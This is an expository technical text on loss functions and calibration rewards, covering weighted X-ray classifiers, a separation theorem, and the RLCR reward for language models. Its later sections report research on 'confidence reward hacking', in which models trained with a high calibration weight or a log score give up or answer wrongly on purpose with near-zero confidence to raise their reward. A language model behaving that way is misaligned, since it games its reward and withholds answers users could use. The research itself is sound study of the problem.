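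*Costly learning* applies the rational inattention model to a machine. Under this model, training may not adopt a way of learning that would lower the loss if its cost is greater than the reduction. The network trained at 0.9 learned more than the one trained at 0.99. The extra information lowers the 0.9 loss by about 0.10 but the 0.99 loss by only about 0.04. If the cost of learning it were 0.07, for example, it would be worth learning at 0.9 but not at 0.99, which matches the pattern in the table.

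The general test uses the same cancellation as the proof that a stronger reward never makes a forecaster worse. Swapping what the networks have learned, in pairs or in longer cycles, must not lower the total loss, because the learning costs cancel. The data passed narrowly. Compared with the network trained at 0.9, the one trained at 0.7 lowers the 0.7 loss by 0.02548 and the 0.9 loss by 0.02529, so the extra cost of what it learned would have to lie between those two figures. When Caplin and colleagues repeatedly resampled their images at random, the estimates satisfied the condition exactly in only 53% of the samples. They reply that the test could have failed, because any other assignment of the three networks to the three weights would have violated the condition. Still, the evidence against fixed capacity is much firmer than the evidence for costly learning.

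The cost in this model is a *pseudo-cost*, which need not correspond to computing time, electricity or any other real expense. Caplin and colleagues claim only that the network's predictions look "as if" it had weighed losses against costs, not that it actually does so. Economists often describe firms and consumers in the same way.

Training might behave this way for ordinary reasons. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, point out that programmers often use the loss to set how long and how finely a network trains. In this experiment, the program cut the size of its updates by a factor of ten whenever the loss on a separate set of images stopped improving, and used the same loss to decide when to stop training. Changing the class weight changes when the updates shrink and when training ends. Other researchers have argued that the training procedure favours simpler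 solutions, as if the loss included a penalty for complexity.

### Train without the weights, then adjust

If the weights make the network learn less, a hospital that considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm might do better to leave that preference out of training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained one network with the 99-to-1 weights in its loss. They trained the other on the ordinary log score, then multiplied its probability for the emphasized class by 99 and rescaled so that the probabilities summed to 1. This adjustment turns a 2% chance of pneumonia into 67%. They judged both networks by the 99-to-1 loss, although only the first had been trained on it.

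In this experiment, the network identified which disease an X-ray showed, if any, instead of answering yes or no about pneumonia. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images with a single label and trained for 40 epochs, or passes through the training images, with five runs for each method. They repeated the comparison with three other diseases. They also repeated it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes, using a vision transformer, a newer type of network. For each collection, they emphasized the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

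| Emphasized class | Loss after weighted training | Loss after adjusting afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

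For pneumonia, adjusting afterwards gave a lower loss than weighting at every epoch and in every run. In the other rows, all five adjusted runs beat all five weighted runs, except for infiltration, where the two sets overlapped slightly.

The decisions improved less than the probabilities. Autor and colleagues also scored the networks on whether they picked the right class, with the emphasized class counting 99 times as much. That score rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for pneumothorax, but not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration. For cats, it rose from 0.988 to 0.989. A better probability helps a decision only if it crosses the threshold between one decision and another, and most of these improvements didn't.

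Without the adjustment, the network trained on the ordinary log score did much worse on the 99-to-1 loss than the one with weighted training, because it reported honest probabilities and that loss rewards inflated ones.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two incentives that a loss function gives a network. The incentive to *choose* determines which report minimizes the network's expected loss, given the information it has. The incentive to *learn* is the amount by which more information would reduce that loss. The 99-to-1 weights set the first incentive correctly, since they lead to the inflated reports that the hospital's preferences call for, but they can weaken the second.

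In the extreme case where only pneumonia images counted toward the loss, the network could report a 100% chance of pneumonia for every patient and have zero loss. Using the X-ray could not lower the loss, even though the penalty for missing pneumonia would be as large as before.

With 99-to-1 weights the effect is less complete but still large. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and closer study of the image would move that to either 80% or 20%. Under the ordinary log score, the network would report 50% before the closer look and either 80% or 20% afterwards. Under the weighted loss, it would report 99% before and either 99.7% or 96% afterwards. Because these reports hardly change, the closer look lowers the expected loss by only 0.004 with class weights of 0.99 and 0.01, about a twenty-fourth of the 0.096 reduction with weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

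Raising the weight on pneumonia has two opposing effects on the incentive to learn. It penalizes each unit of error on a pneumonia image more heavily, which makes learning more valuable. But it also moves the best report towards 100%, where there is little error left to remove. With these particular weights, the second effect is larger for beliefs above 1%, and the first is larger below that. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted loss gives more reason to learn at extreme probabilities. This exception matters for pneumonia because most patients' chances of having it are around 1% or lower. The weights strengthen the incentive to tell a 0.1% case from a 0.5% case, even though they weaken the incentive to tell a 20% case from an 80% case.

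There is also a more ordinary statistical explanation, that weighting leaves the network with fewer useful examples. Only about 0.3% of the images in the multi-disease experiment, or roughly 200 training images, showed pneumonia. Weighting them 99 to 1 puts almost a quarter of the total weight on those 200, so their quirks have a large influence on the network. In CIFAR-10, the weights put 92% of the total on the tenth of the images that show cats, so the network learns little from the rest. Autor and colleagues reject a version of this explanation because, if it were right, training without weights would win even without the adjustment. That isn't convincing, because an unadjusted network reports the wrong numbers for the weighted loss however good its information is. Its poor score therefore isn't evidence about whether the weighted network had noisier information. Weaker incentives and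 fewer useful examples may both contribute, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

The size of the effect may also depend on the task. When the only question was whether a patient had pneumonia, Autor and colleagues called the differences "economically small". They suggest that the problem grows with the number of classes.

### The same preference at three different sizes

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models training as choosing a distribution of beliefs to minimize the sum of a *friction* and the average loss from making the best report for each belief. The friction represents whatever makes sharper predictions harder to reach, such as limited data, a penalty for complexity or stopping training early. Multiplying the loss by a constant greater than 1 doesn't change the best report for each belief, but it makes the friction matter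 less, as raising k/L did for the forecaster who paid for information.

So the statement that pneumonia counts 99 times as much doesn't fully specify the incentive. Weights of 99 and 1 lead to the same reports as weights of 1 and 1/99, but every loss is 99 times larger. The value of a small piece of evidence depends on how sharply Savage's bowl curves at the current belief. The next table gives the curvature under three pairs of weights, relative to the ordinary log score, which has weights of 1 and 1:

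| Belief in pneumonia | Weights 99 and 1 | Weights 1.98 and 0.02 | Weights 1 and 1/99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 50 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The weights in all three columns express the same preference. At every belief, those in the left column make learning more valuable than it is under the ordinary log score, and those in the right column make it less valuable. The middle column, where the weights add up to 2, is the case worked through above.

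Autor and colleagues doubt that scaling up the weights would help in practice. They argue that engineers would usually offset a larger loss by making each update smaller, so the network would train in much the same way. Adam, the algorithm that trained the X-ray networks, does nearly the same thing automatically, because it divides each update by the size of recent gradients. Gans's point applies when part of the friction does not grow with the loss, as with a fixed penalty for complexity.

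Autor and colleagues scaled the weights so that a network that knew only how common each class was would have the same average loss under both methods. This kept size out of the comparison, so their results are about the shape of the loss. In the table, moving down a column changes the incentive by a factor of about 80, and no single multiplier could undo that. By contrast, the calibration weight k in a language model's training multiplies a proper rule by the same number at every belief, so it doesn't favour learning about one range of probabilities over another. The X-ray experiments support the idea that the loss affects what a network learns, but none of them changed only the size of a proper rule.

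Gans also shows that, at their usual scales, the log score gives a stronger incentive to learn than the Brier score at every belief. Multiplying the Brier score by ten reverses this for beliefs between about 5% and 95%.

### When to leave preferences out of training

Gans uses this model to prove a *separation theorem*. Under certain conditions, a network trained on a proper loss without the user's preferences gives information at least as useful as a network trained with them, for any decision about the same yes/no event. It is then best to train the network to state probabilities and apply the preferences afterwards. If a hospital decides that a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 99 times, it can raise its treatment threshold from 1% to about 5% without training a new network.

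The main condition is that putting preferences into the loss makes additional information less valuable. For a yes/no event, the bowl must become flatter at every belief, as in the right column of the table. The network trained with preferences then ends up with beliefs closer to the average. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk is above 12%. One network sorts patients into equal groups at 5% and 15%, and another sorts them into equal groups at 9% and 11%. The doctor treats half the patients if she uses the first network and nobody if she uses the second. Changing the threshold can't recover the distinction that the second network failed to learn.

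For class-weighted log scores, the condition holds only if neither weight is above 1. It fails completely for weights of 99 and 1, and partly for 1.98 and 0.02. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the weights averaged 1 across the ten classes, so the weight on cats was about 9.2. Gans's theorem covers yes/no events and doesn't apply directly to that experiment, but the comparison suggests that his condition is stricter than Autor and colleagues needed for their result. Gans notes that where the condition fails, training with preferences could make the network learn more.

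He also assumes that one of the two networks is more informative overall. But one might be better at telling low-risk patients apart and the other at telling high-risk patients apart, so which is more useful would depend on the decision. Researchers could check this by converting both networks' scores to calibrated probabilities and, for each possible threshold, averaging how far the probabilities exceed it, counting those below it as zero. If the theory is right, the network trained without preferences should have the higher average at every threshold. If each network has the higher average at some thresholds, the theory doesn't describe that case.

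Even when the conditions hold, the advice can reverse if people find probabilities hard to use. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received AI predictions and were told they were well calibrated. Many radiologists overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. The combination worked so badly that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

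Gans models this by subtracting the effort of taking in each nat of information from the user's benefit. Suppose a detailed tool improves her decisions by 10 units and provides 0.3 nats, while a cruder tool trained with her preferences improves them by 8 units and provides 0.1 nats. If each nat takes 5 units of effort, the detailed tool is better, with a net benefit of 8.5 units compared with 7.5. If each nat takes 20 units, the cruder tool is better, with a net benefit of 6 units compared with 4. If the effort per nat were high enough, she would ignore the detailed tool but still use the cruder one.

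This reversal occurs only if the user has to use each tool's output unchanged. If the designer can convert the detailed probabilities into three risk bands or a recommendation, users get most of the saving in effort and the network still learns as much as it can. It would make sense to try that before building the preferences into training.

Gans thinks the same advice applies to the parts of a language model system that judge whether a draft answer is safe or good enough to show. These parts are also classifiers, so designers can train them to state honest probabilities and decide separately how cautious to be. Autor (2026), in *MIT 14.662 Spring 2026, Lecture 3*, adds that the network in the CIFAR experiments belongs to the same family as language models. But it learned differently, because the training program had the right label for every photograph and could work out directly how to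 change the network's score. In reinforcement learning, the program has only the rewards for the responses it sampled.

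## Equal reward for being right and for being calibrated

Unlike the X-ray classifiers, a language model chooses its own answers, so its reward has to encourage good answers as well as honest probabilities. In July 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed a simple reward that does both, called *RLCR* (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses what might be wrong with the answer and states a confidence q. It earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that 1 or 0, so the calibration weight k is 1.

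### Rewarding only right answers

With k = 0, a model that knows a date and a model that guesses it correctly both get a reward of 1. A guess with a 20% chance of being right gets 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is always the better strategy.

Damani and colleagues trained a HotpotQA model this way, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. The model didn't state a confidence during training. Afterwards, they added an unfinished sentence about its confidence to each response and let the model fill in a number. These confidences had an AUROC of 0.50 and both an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures, and almost all of this model's confidences were above 90%.

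In *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, co-lead author Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. That was true on datasets the model hadn't trained on, where the average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, which it had trained on, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The starting model was very overconfident and was right only 40% of the time. Training made it right more often, which narrowed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, but didn't reward it for lowering its confidence.

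Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, had models state their confidence during training as well. Even so, models whose reward ignored that confidence were more overconfident than models trained with any of the seven calibration rewards in the comparison.

### Why the likeliest answer is still the best one

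With k = 1, the rewards look like this:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, the correctness reward is p on average and the Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Subtracting one from the other gives

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

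The model does best to state a confidence q equal to p, the answer's chance of being right, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, an honest model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this theorem. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. With honest confidence, they earn 0.36 and 0.16 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, although it would be the best choice under the Brier reward alone.

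A guess with a 20% chance of being right is still worth making if the model reports 20% confidence, because the average reward is 0.04. If the model reports 100%, the average reward is −0.6.

The theorem establishes which answer is best, but training also depends on how much better it is. Under a correctness-only reward, raising the chance of success by ten percentage points always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, it adds 0.01 if the chance goes from 0% to 10% and 0.19 if it goes from 90% to 100%, so the model gains little from its first progress on a question it nearly always gets wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about the top row of the table, where a right answer earns no more than a wrong one, and suggests that this could make the outcome of training depend heavily on the mix of questions.

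The theorem extends to other scoring rules. Let λ be the correctness reward, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the penalties for stating q when the answer is right and when it is wrong. An honest model earns

λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0)

on average. The slope of this expression is λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. The terms for the change in the report cancel, because the honest report is already the best one. A better answer therefore never earns less as long as

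S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

So λ must be at least as large as the most that being right can add to an honest report's calibration penalty. A model that honestly reports 5% and is right gets a larger calibration penalty than if it had been wrong, and the correctness reward has to make up the difference. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, which reaches 1 at p = 0, so λ = 1 is just enough, and any k above 1 would break the condition. A large enough λ will always work if the difference has an upper limit, as it does for the Brier score but not for the log score.

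*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) relates the RLCR reward to the payoff of a user who accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. An accepted answer is worth 1 − t to her if it is right and −t if it is wrong, and an answer she ignores is worth nothing. At t = 0.9, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones. The RLCR reward is exactly twice her average payoff over all values of t from 0 to 1. At 70% confidence, for example, the average payoff is 0.455 for a right answer and −0.245 for a wrong one, and the RLCR rewards are 0.91 and −0.49. Weighting correctness and calibration equally therefore suits a developer who considers every threshold equally likely. If most users are cautious, the developer might prefer a rule that gives high thresholds more weight.

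### Results on HotpotQA and unfamiliar questions

A HotpotQA question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions had both useful paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The researchers used GRPO with 32 responses per question and no KL penalty, and they didn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, as GRPO usually does. They also rewarded the model for following the required response format.

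One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with both useful paragraphs missing. The model trained for correctness alone answered "American". The RLCR model noted that the remaining paragraphs listed his French and Italian films but not his nationality, and it answered "French" with 40% confidence. The expected answer was "Lithuanian-born French", and the scoring program required an exact match, so "French" would also count as wrong. To be well calibrated under this reward, a model's confidence has to account for the chance that the program rejects a reasonable answer.

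Damani and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both useful paragraphs present, and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
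| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The improvement in calibration is far too large to be due to chance, but the loss of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy on HotpotQA could be, since each figure has a margin of error of about three points. However, RLCR was also slightly less accurate on new questions with paragraphs removed (44.4% against 46.0%) and in repeats of the experiment with two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. When Tan and colleagues ran the same comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy at k = 1 was lower in nine of ten groups of questions, though never by much more than two points. A real loss of about one point therefore seems plausible.

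The benefit also varied between models. OLMo-2's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with correctness-only training. Qwen3's ECE was 0.23 compared with 0.36, and its AUROC was only 0.58.

The model's ECE averaged 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets but varied widely. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA, 0.34 on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA. The model was right only 12% of the time on SimpleQA and 91% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so ECEs this large mean it was overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA. It seems to have kept giving the middling confidences that suited HotpotQA. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because near-certainty is close to calibrated when 91% of the answers are right.

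The RLCR confidences still helped choose between answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to a question and took a vote, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than counting votes equally. If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidences in different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found that the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions.

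### Results on mathematics

Damani and colleagues also trained on 15,000 math problems with numerical answers, which a program can check reliably. On three math test sets, the model trained with RLCR was right 72.7% of the time, and the model trained only for correctness was right 72.9% of the time. RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the model's comments on its own solutions were mostly generic.

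To improve the comments, the researchers tried a short supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 critique 500 of the starting model's solutions, then trained the starting model to imitate the results. After RLCR training, this version had an ECE of 0.08, and its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 without the warm-up.

One problem asked how many different films five friends had watched, given that they had watched some of them together. The right answer was 63, and all three trained models got it wrong. The correctness-only model answered 91 and gave a confidence of 90%. The ordinary RLCR model answered 71, noted that the question might be ambiguous, and gave a confidence of 60%. The model with the warm-up answered 76, but noted that its solution had added back some films for no clear reason, and gave a confidence of 30%.

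The warm-up made the model much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. This version was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR and 52.5% for correctness-only training. It often worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this on non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%. The ECE also rose, from 0.18 to 0.21, so the model lost some of its apparent advantage in calibration as it gave fewer wrong answers.

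A deliberately wrong answer would look much the same, but the reward is unlikely to have caused this. The model received no reward on these tasks during training, and at k = 1 a wrong answer never earns more than an honest attempt. The researchers blame a habit of writing numbers that the model picked up from the mathematics problems.

### A separate model for the confidence

Another option is to train the answering model for correctness alone and use a separate classifier to estimate the probability that an answer is right, given the question, the reasoning and the answer. Because the classifier's loss has no effect on the answering model, a badly chosen calibration reward can't make the answers worse. Gans recommends this kind of separation for the parts of a system that judge draft answers.

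Damani and colleagues trained two such classifiers, one on the log score and one on the Brier score. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the answering model. The table compares their ECE with RLCR's:

| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar, after HotpotQA training | Mathematics | Unfamiliar, after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, log score | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
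| Classifier, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| RLCR, no warm-up | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

RLCR did at least as well in every column. On mathematics, however, both classifiers better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.67 for RLCR without the warm-up.

The classifiers' averages on unfamiliar questions hide even larger differences between datasets than RLCR's do. The two classifiers performed almost equally well on HotpotQA, the dataset they were trained on. But the log-score classifier had an ECE of 0.64 on SimpleQA and 0.07 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the Brier-score classifier had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA and 0.63 on GSM8K.

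The main drawback of a classifier is that the developer has to train a second large model and run it on every answer. RLCR uses only one model, but its responses are longer. On HotpotQA they averaged 249 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 92 for correctness-only training.

A classifier does have an advantage in training, since RLCR relies on whatever confidences the model writes. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that these tend to collapse to a few values. The RLCR model used the whole range on HotpotQA, but in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), one RLCR-trained model gave only confidences of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on a mathematics dataset.

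A linear probe needs much less compute than a second language model, although the probe that Damani and colleagues tried barely separated right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports better results from probing the internal activations of a model that forecasts events. The probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, and both had an AUROC of about 0.76. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activation patterns that predict whether an answer is right are largely unrelated to those that predict the confidence the model states. A model's activations can therefore contain useful information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

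### Does discussing uncertainty help?

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by adding or removing the discussion when they tested the models trained on HotpotQA:

| Training | Discusses uncertainty in the test | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |
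| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement came from training with the calibration reward, and the discussion of uncertainty added a little. Even that small effect may be overestimated for RLCR, because the model had always discussed its uncertainty in training and might do worse without the discussion simply because the format was new.

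The researchers also tested whether the discussions contain useful information. They trained one set of classifiers on responses from the correctness-only model and another on RLCR responses with the final confidence removed. At 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers trained on RLCR responses were better calibrated. At 7 billion there was little difference, presumably because a larger classifier can find the weak points in a solution without the discussion.

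This doesn't show that the discussion influences the confidence. The discussion of Sernas's nationality, for instance, ends by calling the confidence relatively low. A small classifier could use that remark even if the reasoning before it had no effect on the number. In another test, the researchers kept the answer fixed and had the model write its discussion several times. The confidence usually changed little, and averaging it across the discussions improved the Brier score only slightly. The mathematics warm-up is better evidence that the content matters, since more specific critiques came with a much higher AUROC, but the warm-up could have changed other things about the model.

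### Only one weight

Damani and colleagues compared only k = 1 and k = 0. Calibration was much better at k = 1, but a weight of 0.1 might have done as well, since the honest report is the best one at any positive k. The two models also differed in more than k, because the correctness-only model never practised stating a confidence.

The same weight can also have very different effects in another setting. Xuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions using a search engine. On one set of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model was right 43.1% of the time after correctness-only training, 44.5% with k = 1/3 and only 22.3% with k = 1. After the same three kinds of training, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 61.1%, 67.7% and 65.2% of the time. Training length may also matter. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, accuracy under RLCR peaked after about 400 training steps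 and then fell while the Brier score kept improving.

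## Raising the calibration reward above the correctness reward

At k = 1, the correctness reward is only just large enough to make every honest attempt worthwhile. If k is any higher, a model gets more reward on some questions by answering wrongly on purpose, or declining to answer, and stating a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. They worked out which rewards encourage it, then trained models on some of those rewards to see whether it happened.

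### When giving up pays

An honest attempt with probability p of being right earns p on average for correctness and loses kp(1 − p) to the Brier penalty, which leaves

p − kp(1 − p).

A surely wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 at every k. The attempt earns less than that when k(1 − p) is greater than 1, or in other words when

p < 1 − 1/k.

If k is 1 or less, no question meets this condition. At k = 2, questions meet it if the model has less than a 50% chance of answering them correctly. For example, an attempt with a 30% chance of success earns an average of 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 at k = 1 and 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 at k = 2.

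| Chance of being right | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.75 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.35 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

In the k = 2 column, the reward is lower when the model has a 30% chance of being correct than when it has a 10% chance, and it is lowest at 25%. A model that starts at 10% on a question and gets slightly better therefore earns less reward, even if its confidence is perfectly honest. Trying earns more than giving up only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

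Although k = 1 is an exact threshold, the incentive to give up grows gradually above it. The most a model can gain by giving up is (k − 1)²/(4k), which is 0.002 at k = 1.1 and 0.125 at k = 2. A difference of 0.002 might be too small to affect a noisy training run. Tan and colleagues tried the Brier reward only at k = 1 and k = 2, so their experiments don't show where between the two models start giving up.

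### The log score needs a floor

Under the log score, the average penalty for an honest report is the entropy h(p), so an honest attempt earns p − kh(p) on average. At k = 1, this is negative whenever p is below about 65%. For example, an attempt with a 60% chance of success earns an average of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07.

With the Brier score, lowering k to 1 removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, but with the log score no positive k does. A right answer stated with confidence c earns 1 + k ln c, which falls without limit as c approaches zero, so a deliberately wrong answer always earns more when the chance of success is low enough. That threshold falls as k shrinks, and at k = 0.1 it is about 1 in 8,000.

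Clipping the confidence removes even those cases. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models stated a whole number from 0 to 100, which the training program converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. The most a right answer can lose is then k ln 202, or about 5.3k. With k = 1/ln 202, roughly 0.19, the correctness reward of 1 exactly offsets that loss, so a right answer never earns less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Clipping alone would not be enough, since at k = 1 a right answer with the lowest confidence earns −4.3. Clipping also makes a model with a 0.1% chance of being right report 0.5%, but this hardly matters for most purposes. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes similar clipping for a log-type reward built from penalties for error.

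### A test for any reward

Damani and colleagues assumed a fixed correctness reward plus a scoring rule. Tan and colleagues allow any pair of functions, f(c) for a right answer stated with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one, and prove that honest effort is a best strategy exactly when three conditions hold:

- At every confidence c, f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c.
- This shared value is never positive.
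- At confidences approaching zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition can be rewritten as cf′(c) + (1 − c)g′(c) = 0. If the model's true chance of being right is c, reporting slightly more than c gains as much on average from right answers as it loses from wrong ones, so the model gains nothing by moving away from c. The second condition makes f rise with confidence and g fall, which ensures that the honest report is the best one rather than the worst.

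The third condition is the one that prevents giving up. As with a fixed correctness reward, the slope of an honest model's average reward is what a right answer earns minus what a wrong one earns at the same confidence:

f(p) − g(p).

Being right more often therefore increases the expected reward whenever a right answer earns more than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Since f only rises with confidence and g only falls, we only need to check this at zero confidence. The Brier reward meets this condition for k up to 1. The Brier score alone does not, because at zero confidence it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The unclipped log score fails at every k. A reward for correctness alone meets the condition, but only in a weak sense, because it gives the same expected reward whatever confidence is stated.

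A developer might want a model to give up on questions it would probably get wrong, for instance where a bad guess could spread a falsehood. Tan and colleagues do this by starting with a reward that passes the test, choosing a confidence t, and subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. Applied to the RLCR reward (k = 1) with t = 25%, this produces exactly half the k = 2 reward, plus a constant. If the model's chance of being right is p, an honest attempt then earns (p − 0.25)² on average, while a surely wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.0625, so giving up is better whenever p is below 50%. Tan and colleagues describe t as the confidence below which giving up is better, but for this reward that threshold is 2t. A developer who wants the model to try whenever its chance of being right is above 25% should therefore set t to 12.5%.

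### What happened to a 3-billion-parameter model

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on four sets of questions. Two of them, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain mathematics problems. The other two are HotpotQA and HotpotQA-Modified, in which easy questions come with both useful paragraphs, medium ones with one and hard ones with neither. The researchers sorted the BigMath problems by how often another model solved them and the DeepMath problems by a difficulty rating from GPT-4o.

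They first fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 of its own responses to teach it the format. Then they ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 64 questions and eight responses per question, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards. The table gives the accuracy afterwards:

| Questions | Correctness only | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log, k = 1 | Log, k = 0.19 |
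|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| BigMath, medium | 75% | 75% | 75% | 70% | 74% |
| BigMath, hard | 32% | 31% | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| DeepMath, medium | 39% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| DeepMath, hard | 42% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 63% | 63% | 53% | 20% | 63% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 43% | 42% | 23% | 6% | 42% |
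| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 21% |
| HotpotQA | 66% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Training on the Brier or log score alone, with no correctness reward, took accuracy to 0.03% or less in every row.

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling k eliminated about a sixth of the model's right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as we would expect from a model that gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. The log score at k = 1, which has the higher threshold, reduced accuracy more than the Brier score at k = 2 on BigMath and HotpotQA-Modified. Both reduced accuracy to zero on DeepMath, and neither reduced it much on HotpotQA.

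Tan and colleagues picked out three HotpotQA-Modified questions to show how the model responded at the last training step of the run with k = 2. On the first, all eight responses named the same television production company, with confidences of 60% or 70%. On the third, all eight gave up, with some version of "Unknown" or "Not provided" and a confidence of 0. On the second, six gave up in the same way, and the other two answered "Hog" with confidences of 60% and 70%.

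When the useful paragraphs were missing, the correctness-only model still got a fifth of the questions right from what it already knew. A user who received its guess with "20%" beside it could decide whether to use it, though a user may not object to "Unknown", which is at least frank. But the model has no incentive to be frank when it gives a wrong answer, because a made-up name with a confidence of 0 would earn the same reward as "Unknown".

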